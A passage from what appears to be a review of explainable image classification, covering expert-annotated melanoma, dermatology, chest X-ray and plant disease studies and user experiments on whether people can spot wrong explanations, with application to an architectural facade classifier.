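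A single annotator may have lowered the overlap for nevi. The list of features includes "melanoma simulator", a harmless lesion that looks like melanoma. One dermatologist chose it for most of the nevi, and because one vote was enough to label an image with a feature, the classifier learned to give it as its most common explanation for a nevus. Many clinicians in the study disagreed with it. The term is also an odd reason for a diagnosis, because someone can only call a lesion a simulator after deciding that it is not melanoma. The annotators could use the term freely because they had the biopsy result, but the clinicians had to diagnose the lesion from the image.

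Chanda and colleagues also compared the classifier's heatmaps with the areas marked by clinicians. The average overlap was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the network trained without annotations. Some of this improvement is by design, because the training loss penalised heatmaps that differed from the annotators' marks. To test faithfulness separately, the researchers scrambled the pixels that the heatmap highlighted as important and measured how much the network's output changed. They report that the explanations remained faithful.

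### Accuracy, confidence and trust

In the second phase, the clinicians saw the classifier's diagnosis but no explanation. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3%. In the third phase they also saw the explanation, and their balanced accuracy rose only to 73.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the clinicians, 52 did better in the third phase than in the second, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

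The explanations had a clearer effect on the clinicians' confidence and trust. Compared with the second phase, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the classifier's decisions rose by about 18%. They also followed the classifier slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the classifier was wrong, the share who agreed with it rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase could also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that more trust is a benefit, because doctors who trust a system more without getting better at spotting its mistakes may be worse off.

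Chanda and colleagues expected clinicians to trust the classifier more when its reasons resembled their own. In cases where both had reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in their reasons was only 0.09. It was 0.23 for melanoma and −0.10 for nevi, and the researchers suspect that the unpopular "melanoma simulator" explanation caused the difference. Agreement on the diagnosis itself mattered far more. On a scale from 1 to 10, clinicians gave an average trust score of 7.55 when they agreed with the classifier and 4.80 when they did not.

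Experience also made some difference. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained more from the explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. A list of technical features is probably of little use to someone who doesn't know what they look like.

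### The group's eye-tracking study of 2025

The group's next study did find an improvement in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists, from assistant dermatologists to clinic directors, to diagnose 16 photographs each, half of which showed melanomas. They first saw only the classifier's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same photographs again with explanations added. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

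Each of the 16 photographs is worth 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half a photograph per dermatologist. Thirty-four participants improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers ran the study partly over webcams and partly with dedicated eye-tracking equipment. The 25 dermatologists who used the equipment gained an average of 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

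Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from the 2024 result. The new classifier was more accurate, at 86.5% on its main test set. Participants only had to give a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. The new system also showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier one listed every feature it predicted, including doubtful ones. If the shorter display caused the difference, a museum app might also do better to show one well-supported part than every arch the detector reports.

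The order of the phases could also have contributed. In both studies, everyone saw the explanations last, after judging the same photographs with the classifier's diagnosis alone, and a second look might itself improve accuracy. Chanda and colleagues think this probably had little effect, citing research in which doctors had limited memory for medical images they had seen before. A control group that saw the diagnosis without explanations both times would show how much the second look matters.

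The improved classifier's explanations are also less closely connected to its diagnoses. The 2024 version derived the diagnosis from the features. So that the 2025 version could train on photographs without annotations, the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features. The outputs share most of the network, but the design does not force the diagnosis to depend on the feature named in the explanation. The explanation can still help dermatologists by drawing their attention to something useful in the picture, even if the classifier reached its diagnosis another way.

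The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. With explanations on the screen, dermatologists made an average of 16.7 fixations per case when they agreed with the classifier and 22.7 when they disagreed. Without explanations, the averages were 14.2 and 19.6. People evidently look more closely at a case when the classifier contradicts them. But when the classifier was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference in fixations between the phases with and without explanations, so there is no sign that the explanations prompted dermatologists to examine its errors more closely. Chanda and colleagues also acknowledge that eye movements don't show why someone looked at a spot.

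### Regions and features marked by dermatologists

Both melanoma studies built on earlier work by Raluca Jalaboi and her colleagues, who asked dermatologists to name and mark features on ordinary photographs of skin diseases. The resulting dataset, DermXDB, covers acne, actinic keratosis (rough patches caused by sun damage), psoriasis, seborrheic dermatitis, viral warts and vitiligo. Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023) used 524 of its photographs in *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Eight board-certified dermatologists had diagnosed the diseases in these photographs, listed the features that supported each diagnosis and outlined those features.

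They trained 11 common image classifiers on half of the photographs and produced Grad-CAM heatmaps for the other half. For each photograph, they combined all the areas outlined by the dermatologists into one map and compared it with the heatmap using a version of the Dice coefficient that allows for shades between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_p \min(G_p, E_p)}{\sum_p G_p + \sum_p E_p}$$

For each pixel $p$, $G_p$ is the strength of the heatmap and $E_p$ is the value on the dermatologists' map. The classifiers scored between 0.35 and 0.46. To find out what a good score would be, the researchers compared each dermatologist's outlines with the combined outlines of the other seven, which gave an average score of 0.66. A classifier that scored 0.66 would therefore match the group as well as a typical member does, and a score of 1 is not a realistic target.

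A network's agreement with the dermatologists was a poor predictor of how well it diagnosed diseases. NASNetMobile, a small network designed for phones, had the second-best heatmap score, 0.44, while VGG16, an older design, was among the three worst at 0.35. But VGG16 diagnosed each of the six diseases better than NASNetMobile did.

All 11 networks correctly diagnosed one photograph of vitiligo, but the heatmaps suggested that four of them, including VGG16, had focused on the watermark instead of the skin. Jalaboi and colleagues found this by looking at example heatmaps, and an average score over 263 test photographs would not have revealed it.

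They also measured how much of each type of feature the heatmaps covered. All the networks beat the average dermatologist on blackheads, whiteheads and pustules, but none matched the dermatologists on larger features such as plaques, which are raised patches of skin. The success with small features is less impressive than it sounds, because this measure, called sensitivity, doesn't penalise a heatmap for extending beyond the marked area. A heatmap that highlights a whole cheek can cover every blackhead on it even if the network recognised none of them.

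Named features make a more specific comparison possible. *DermX* (Jalaboi, Faye and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier that gives a diagnosis together with the features behind it. The journal version (2023) reports scores for two variants. The first scored 0.77 for choosing the same features as the dermatologists and 0.39 for locating them in the same places, and the second scored 0.79 and 0.35. A classifier can apparently report the right feature while its heatmap highlights a different area. It may have inferred the feature from the rest of the image, for example by recognising the disease and predicting the features that usually occur with it. The heatmap may also be an inaccurate record of what the network used.

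### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Radiologists have provided a similar reference for chest X-rays. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven widely used heatmap methods on ten conditions, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Doctors could use heatmaps to see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones, as Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains, but only if the heatmaps are accurate.

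Ridley writes in *Solving the 'black box'*, a report for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, that all seven methods located the conditions less accurately than radiologists did. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape. Different measures may explain why this seems to contradict the result for blackheads. A highlighted region that covers a tiny abnormality and a large area around it gets a perfect score for coverage but a low score for precise location.

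Grad-CAM was also more accurate when the model was more confident in its diagnosis. The heatmap is therefore least likely to be in the right place when the model is unsure, which is when a radiologist is most likely to want an explanation. When a heatmap is misplaced, the radiologists' markings cannot show whether the model relied on the wrong area or Grad-CAM highlighted an area the model did not use.

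### How far experts agree with one another

The overlap of 0.28 between clinicians in the melanoma study seems very low compared with the agreement on another set of dermatologists' labels. *SkinCon* (2023) describes a dataset of 3,886 photographs labelled with 48 clinical concepts. When two dermatologists with 12 and 5 years of experience independently labelled part of the dataset, they agreed with the existing labels 94% of the time.

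The two figures measure different things, because a percentage of this kind usually counts a concept that both people left unticked as an agreement, while the Dice coefficient ignores it. In a sample of 323 SkinCon photographs, a dermatologist checked 1,082 concept labels, or about 3.3 per photograph. If the 94% covers all 48 concepts, a person who ticked nothing would agree with the labels about 93% of the time. The same problem would affect MonuMAI. A typical facade there has only a few of the fourteen kinds of part, so two historians could name completely different parts and still agree on most of the list.

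Statisticians often correct for chance agreement with a measure called kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) uses it to compare the diagnoses of six dermatologists with each other, with those of neural networks and with the correct answers. The dermatologists also struggled with the images that were difficult for the networks. It is therefore doubtful that the networks' errors on these images come only from bad reasoning, since the images may not contain enough information for anyone to diagnose them correctly.

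That study combined the group's opinions into a single reference by keeping only cases with a majority diagnosis. Because six people can split evenly, the researchers had the most experienced dermatologist assess the images again to reduce the number of ties, which in effect let one person vote twice.

Two experts can also give different reasons for a diagnosis without either being wrong. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, combined four public datasets into 20,411 records that use the same list of 48 features. They trained models to sort the records into nine broad groups of skin conditions, then removed features one by one. Some features were redundant, and a fairly small but varied selection was enough. Models that had only shapes or only colours did worse. If several combinations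 of features lead to the same diagnosis, two dermatologists may cite different ones, and a low overlap between them does not mean that one has misread the lesion. Similarly, a classifier's explanation may be sound even if it differs from a particular expert's.

No comparable figure exists for the MonuMAI graph. EXPLANet's average of 0.93 differences per photograph would be easier to interpret if two art historians each explained the same facades and the researchers calculated the distance between their graphs. A distance of 0.93 would be very good if the historians differed by two links on average, but it would suggest errors in the classifier or in the shared graph if they hardly ever differed.

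### Correcting a plant disease classifier

All of these studies used experts' judgments either as training data or as a standard for comparison. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues had already tried a more ambitious method called explanatory interactive learning, in which an expert can object to a classifier's explanations and the classifier is retrained accordingly. The corrections come from a person looking at explanations, rather than from a fixed graph as in SHAP-Backprop.

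The classifier selects a picture, predicts its class and explains the prediction, and the expert checks both the prediction and the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the expert marks what the classifier should not have used. The classifier then trains again with this feedback, and the process repeats until the classifier is good enough or time runs out.

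Feedback on an explanation can enter the training in two ways. One is to add counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the same label but with the irrelevant area scrambled or replaced. The classifier then sees that the area can change without affecting the answer. The other is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^{2} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

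The first term measures wrong answers, and the last is a standard term that keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small. The middle term adds the expert's input. For picture $n$, $A_{nd}$ is 1 where the expert has ruled out region $d$ and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how strongly the predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_{nk}$ of the classes $k$ respond to $h_{nd}$, the network's internal data for that region. A network that responds strongly to a ruled-out region therefore has a higher loss. The factor $c_k$ adjusts for classes with few examples, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

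Schramowski and colleagues first tested both methods with simulated experts, on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in training but was random in the test. Without feedback, the network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the penalty.

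In their main case, a real research problem, plant scientists wanted to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes a destructive leaf-spot disease. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them daily for five days. Some photographs were ordinary colour images. Others were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many narrow bands of light, including some outside the visible range. Only about half of the samples from infected plants had visible spots.

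A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Its heatmaps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from that under healthy ones. In a field, where there is no agar, the network would not have had the signal it relied on.

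A plant biologist examined the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers used her rule to make a mask for each image, allowing the leaf and forbidding everything else, and retrained the networks with the penalty. The experiment simulates the interaction, because she did not go through the loop image by image. It shows what one general rule from an expert can achieve, but not how many corrections a person would need to make when no such rule exists.

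The table gives the balanced accuracy before and after the correction. For the last two rows, the researchers replaced the background of the test images with an average colour, calculated from either the backgrounds or the whole images in the training set.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
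| Hyperspectral, average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average colour of whole image | 50% | 82% |

Correction made the hyperspectral network less accurate on the original images, as expected after removing a useful clue, but more accurate on the altered images. With two classes, a balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so changing the background was enough to make the uncorrected network useless. These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they measure how well the network classifies images when the agar no longer indicates the class.

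The correction also seems to have been less complete than the heatmaps suggested. After retraining, the heatmaps lay only on the leaf, and for infected samples they often picked out the spots. But accuracy fell from 95% to 87% or 82% when the background changed. The network may still have relied partly on the agar in a way the heatmaps did not show, or the artificial backgrounds may have been unlike anything in its training.

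Schramowski and colleagues could not make the network trained on ordinary colour images ignore the background completely, whatever settings they tried, so its small loss of accuracy does not show that the method succeeded. This network had less useful information about the leaf because colour photographs do not record the wavelengths that the hyperspectral network mainly used.

The researchers state that the method assumes both the explanation and the expert's feedback are faithful. If a heatmap wrongly shows that a network uses the agar, the expert will correct a fault that doesn't exist, and if it wrongly shows that the network uses the leaf, she will approve a network that still relies on the agar.

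### Lists, regions and links

The experts in these studies provided different kinds of knowledge, and only some of it could be compared with a classifier's explanations in the way the MonuMAI graph can.

| Work | Named features | Marked regions | Links from features to classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | 18 | Yes | Each feature indicates melanoma or nevus |
| Jalaboi and colleagues | Clinical terms such as "plaque" | Yes | Only through the diagnosis of each photograph |
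| Saporta and colleagues | None, only the ten conditions | Yes | None |
| Schramowski and colleagues | None | Leaf or background | None |

The melanoma list is already a small expert graph, with 18 features, two classes and one link for each feature. Comparing it with the 2024 classifier's rule, as Bennetot and colleagues compared graphs for Greybox, would expose the problem with the nevus explanations. The rule gives the eight nevus features no influence, so their links would be missing and the distance between the graphs would be eight. But the comparison would not reveal the problem with "melanoma simulator". The experts themselves had listed it as a sign of a nevus, and it was rejected only when clinicians looked at actual lesions.

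A graph would add more for the six diseases in DermXDB, because some features occur in several of them. Plaques, for example, are a sign of psoriasis but also appear in other conditions in the dataset. A heatmap that covers a plaque does not show whether the network counted it for or against psoriasis. Given each feature's contribution to each disease, a researcher could check its direction against the graph. Jalaboi and colleagues similarly note that dermatologists often need an explanation to identify the feature that separates psoriasis from a similar disease, rather than everything that is wrong with the skin.

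A graph can contain only features that experts know and can name, which is a problem for the sugar beet leaves. After its correction, the hyperspectral network still recognised infected leaves that had no visible symptoms, and Schramowski and colleagues admit that even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation would be at that stage. The biologist's mask allows any evidence on the leaf, so it does not settle the question. A graph that linked only leaf spots to the disease and, like the MonuMAI graph, treated everything else as untypical would count these early detections as errors of reasoning, although detecting the disease before spots appear may be the network's most useful ability.

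## Experiments on whether people can recognise a wrong explanation

The biologist who checked the sugar beet heatmaps could decide easily, because the agar around a leaf is plainly not part of the leaf. A wrong explanation from a part-based classifier is harder to spot, because it may name a part that is typical of the predicted style, and the art historian has to notice that this facade doesn't have it. Several experiments have measured how well people check explanations, but most of the participants were lay people recruited online or through a university. Art historians know far more about their subject, so their results could be better or worse.

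### Checking and correcting named features

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested two concept bottleneck models. Like Greybox, these detect named features, called concepts, and pass them to a logistic regression. Of the 705 lay participants, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Guessing would be right half the time in both tasks.

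Each classifier used six features, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. One group of participants worked alone and another saw only the classifier's answer. A third group also saw which features the classifier had detected, and a fourth could switch features on or off to see whether the answer changed. Everyone judged ten items. The classifier was right about eight of them, but nobody learned which. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

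| Help from the classifier | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable features | 83% | 83% |

The small differences between the three groups with help could be due to chance. But seeing the features did help people when the classifier got an email wrong. They judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the classifier's answer.

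The features gave no such protection with birds. Judging from the published averages, people working alone were right on roughly 70% of the misclassified birds, while people who saw the answer and the features were right on only 50%. Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences on these birds, so the gap may be due to chance. Still, a wrong label with a plausible list of parts might also sway a historian who would have recognised a facade unaided.

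With birds, the fourth group changed 33% of the wrongly detected features and 5% of the correct ones. Thirty of the 86 people never changed anything, so the others must have corrected about half of the errors. That is low for a list of six features, especially since the researchers had chosen photographs that showed every feature clearly. However, corrections were optional, and some people may have noticed an error and left it alone. An expert check that requires a verdict on every named part should catch more errors.

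Features that are open to interpretation are harder to check. Participants changed only 22% of the wrongly detected email features, and 9% of the correct ones. When two researchers labelled the features independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. Most parts of a facade are probably more like the bird features, but people could disagree about a slightly pointed arch.

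Participants were more accurate on birds for which they changed at least one feature (88% against 79%), although this may be because the people who made changes were more attentive. Editing did not improve accuracy on emails.

False features may also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, Bogani and colleagues looked only at photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. Each false feature lowered the odds of a right answer by 28% among people who could see the features but not edit them, while the odds did not fall among people who could edit. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and the 28% fall could be due to chance. If the effect is real, historians should be allowed to correct the list of parts and run the classifier again, as Greybox allows, instead of only approving or rejecting an explanation.

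Bogani and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which dermatology experts used a concept bottleneck model. The study had no group that worked without the model, saw only its answer, or saw the named features without being able to edit them, so it cannot show whether those features helped the experts.

### Reliance on an irrelevant feature

A part's name doesn't show what the detector responds to, so some explanation methods show other pictures that activate the model in a similar way. If all of these pictures have the same background, the model may be relying on that background.

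Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people would object to an AI that seemed to rely on irrelevant background. They showed 59 people from a university's volunteer pool a simulated AI that labelled photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Five example pictures accompanied each decision, and participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. The researchers varied whether the examples matched the photograph in the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action, and whether they matched its background, which was irrelevant to the danger. The ratings have no chance level to compare against, but a careful reviewer should prefer examples with varied backgrounds.

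Participants gave an average rating of 60.1 when the examples all showed the right distance and 48.5 when the distance varied. The background made no significant difference, with averages of 55.0 when it stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied. Forty people showed little or no preference, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred varied ones. An instruction video had warned them that examples can be too similar and an AI with such examples may fail on other images.

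When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background was constant. They seem to have let consistency in the background, which was irrelevant, partly make up for inconsistency in the distance, which was important.

*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) reports a related difficulty in an earlier experiment with 33 people. Some examples showed various actions but always the right position relative to the tracks, which would suggest that the AI had grasped the general idea of danger. Participants rated these no higher than examples that all showed the same wrong action, although they did notice when the position was wrong.

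Suppose a historian reviews five regions that a detector has labelled "Solomonic column", all showing columns against a blue sky. The historian can easily confirm the spiral shafts, but training in architecture gives no particular reason to look at the sky. Participants in the railway experiment mostly ignored the background even after a warning.

Two other recent studies measured whether explanations help people judge a prediction. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people saw a system's verdict on whether a product was faulty, along with an explanation. They judged whether the verdict was correct and whether the explanation was helpful. An explanation counted as misleading if someone found it helpful but judged the verdict wrongly. The paper's concept-based system had the lowest rate of the three tested, at 3.1% of responses. This percentage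 includes responses to correct verdicts, so it depends partly on how often the system makes mistakes. For facades, it would be more informative to calculate the rate separately for wrong predictions.

*EPIC* (2025) explains predictions by comparing regions of an image with typical examples. Participants could recognise the model's correct predictions but had difficulty identifying the incorrect ones. The paper notes that earlier research found the same pattern with other methods.

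### HIVE

Much of that earlier evidence comes from Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), whose *HIVE* framework compares different kinds of visual explanation on the same tasks. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The main studies used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that people would have to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

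Kim and colleagues tested four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet matches regions of a photograph to small patches of training pictures, called prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree. The prototypes often show parts of a bird, but they are not labelled.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the classifier identified correctly.

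| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes or has just been told. The gap between the first two columns shows how well people separated right predictions from wrong ones. It is largest for ProtoPNet, at about 20 percentage points, and smallest for ProtoTree, at about three. Both methods use prototypes, so basing an explanation on parts of the image does not guarantee that people can check it easily.

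Offering four options was meant to reduce confirmation bias by making people compare explanations instead of approving one. With Grad-CAM, people's accuracy fell from 71.2% when the classifier was right to 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. With BagNet, it fell from 45.6% to 32.0%. A museum could similarly show a historian the arguments for Baroque and Renaissance side by side, but these results give little reason to expect the comparison alone to expose a mistake.

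Another version of the agreement task is closer to the historian's check of each named part. Participants saw a ProtoTree explanation and had to select the first step they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example decision tree, so they did understand the format.

One likely reason is that the models and the participants used different criteria for similarity. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how closely each region of the photograph resembled its prototype. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. They found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. If a model matches two patches by colour while a person compares their shapes, the person cannot follow the model's reasoning even if the explanation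 shows both patches.

MonuMAI's detectors learn from parts that experts have labelled, so what they detect as a rounded arch should be closer to what a historian would call one. A task in *DisParQ* (2026), inspired by HIVE, could test this. Participants see examples of one part that a model has learned, then choose which of four regions in a new image the model will match to it. Historians could do the same with regions labelled "trefoil arch". If they often chose the wrong region, what the detector labels a trefoil arch would differ from what they call one.

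Knowing the right answer could also influence a reviewer. A historian who knows that a facade is Gothic may see a pointed arch where the outline is unclear. Kim and colleagues tested a similar effect by showing some participants the true class of photographs of everyday objects and animals. When the classifier was right, accuracy in the distinction task fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that the class names led people to favour heatmaps that covered the object well. But individual scores varied widely, and with only 50 people per study, such small drops could easily be due to chance. The experiment also used heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether a class name makes people see a part that is absent.

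Participants valued the explanations even though they had performed poorly with them. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they learned their results, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. Historians who say they like an explanation may therefore be no better at finding its errors, and showing them their own mistakes might make them more cautious.

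Davoodi and colleagues object to parts of HIVE's design. They argue that finely graded ratings are unreliable because people interpret vague scales differently. HIVE also hid the strength of each match and separated the prototypes by class, although many of these models use them together. Some of the low scores may therefore come from how the explanations were presented. A trial with historians should show each part's contribution to every style, not just the parts that support the predicted style.

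### Cues the reviewer does not know about

Even a reviewer who checks every part may miss a spurious cue, which often appears with a class in the training pictures but has no real connection to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on such cues. They added the cue to training pictures of one class, then tested the classifiers by adding it to new pictures of other classes. They counted a classifier as faulty if the cue switched its answer more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

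They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before, so they had more relevant experience than most people in HIVE. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

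| Explanation | Sound classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Faulty classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. The explanations made them less enthusiastic, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores gave it a median of 2. The warning also caused some misplaced suspicion of the sound classifier, lowering two of its median ratings, including the one from people who saw no explanation.

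TCAV is the closest of these methods to a part-based explanation because its concepts have names, but someone has to choose them in advance. Adebayo and colleagues showed this limitation with a classifier that estimated age from hand X-rays and relied on a hospital tag for one age group. TCAV revealed the problem when they included the tag as a concept. When they used only anatomical concepts such as "wrist", the scores of the faulty and sound classifiers did not differ significantly. Even a known cue was hard to detect if it was a subtle background blur.

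A facade classifier has the same limitation, because its list contains only architectural parts. Suppose the detector has learned to report a pointed arch whenever an image contains dark grey stone. The explanation will include a pointed arch but not the stone. The historian will correct a mistake they know to expect, such as a rounded arch labelled as pointed. But if most of the grey buildings do have pointed arches, the historian will usually find the arch at the location given in the explanation and have no reason to suspect that the detector is relying on the stone.

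Heatmaps can show regions that are missing from the list of parts, but Adebayo and colleagues found that they often highlighted the cue even in classifiers that did not rely on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. But it evaluates the methods by computation, and an explanation may contain enough information to reveal a cue without a person being able to see it.

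### Predicting the classifier's answer

People can sometimes discover an unfamiliar cue when they have to predict what a classifier will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After screening, they analysed the results of about 240 people in each of three tasks.

Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They did this three times. Some saw a heatmap with each picture they studied, but nobody saw one while predicting. Each task had two classes, so guessing would be right half the time. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any coloured overlay would make people pay more attention.

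For each round, the researchers calculated how much the explanations helped:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without explanations})}$$

A value above 1 means that the explanations improved people's predictions of the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow. People trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people trained without heatmaps. This gives Grad-CAM an overall utility of 1.34. The unrelated heatmaps had a utility of 0.95, so they did not help. The second task involved leaves from two plant families, and the best methods had a utility of 1.13. The third used two species of fox that the classifier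 often confused. None of the heatmap methods helped there, although understanding a classifier's mistakes is one of the main reasons people want explanations.

The husky and dog-breed studies set different tasks, which may explain why the husky result looks inconsistent with the findings about unknown cues. In the husky task, people saw a series of pictures and had to work out a rule that would apply to new ones, and snow is easy to see. Participants in the dog-breed study had to decide whether they would recommend a classifier.

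Art historians could do a similar prediction task. They would study fifteen facades with their detected parts and contributions, then predict which style the classifier will give to new facades. The classifier should be wrong on half of the new facades, as in the husky task, so that historians can't do well just by knowing the right style. This would test whether they understand the classifier, not whether they agree with its reasons. It might also reveal patterns that a single explanation can't show, such as a tendency to classify a facade as Renaissance when few parts are detected.

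Colin and colleagues also compared the usefulness of each heatmap method with a common measure of its faithfulness, and found a weak and, if anything, negative relationship. A faithful explanation can be too complicated for a reviewer to use, and making it more faithful will not necessarily make it easier to use.

They suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because, as with the rabbit's head, they show which region the classifier used but not what it detected there. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes, which supports this explanation. Named parts supply some of the missing information, since "ogee arch" describes both a shape and a location. *VisionLogic* (2025) has since adapted the design to test explanations based on visual concepts.

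### Are named parts easier to check?

A historian can check a list of named parts against the photograph, but can't check a heatmap this way. An expert graph reduces the work further by recording which styles each part is typical of. The historian doesn't have to remember this and can concentrate more on checking whether the part is in the photograph.

The email experiment gives this argument some support, since named features helped people resist wrong answers, but it compared them with unexplained answers rather than heatmaps. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turned the concepts behind a prediction into simple line drawings, which people interpreted more quickly than heatmaps. The drawings also gave lay people better support in diagnosing skin lesions. However, a separate process produces the drawings after the classifier has made its prediction, so the fact that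 they are easy to understand is no evidence that they are faithful. None of these experiments tested whether people notice more often with named parts than with heatmaps that a part the explanation cites isn't in the image.

Familiar names might also make reviewers too trusting. In the melanoma study, explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised clinicians' trust without clearly improving their diagnoses. Bogani and colleagues found no general rise in trust when they added named features to the system's answer. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who edited features were slightly less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Correcting a system's mistakes may make people more realistic about it, but these participants had chosen to edit the features and may have been more sceptical from the start.

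The expert graph could also bias the historian. If an app shows that experts link pointed arches to Gothic, the historian may feel that the explanation has already been checked and look less carefully for the arch. The app could avoid this by hiding the links until the historian has confirmed which parts are present.

### Blind review, planted errors and several reviewers

In a blind review, the historian would list the visible parts before seeing the classifier's answer or explanation, so that neither could influence the list. An expert will often recognise the style anyway and still expect certain parts. The clinicians in the melanoma study named features first, but the researchers did not test whether this made them better at spotting errors. The closest test here is HIVE's comparison of hidden and visible class names, which found little difference.

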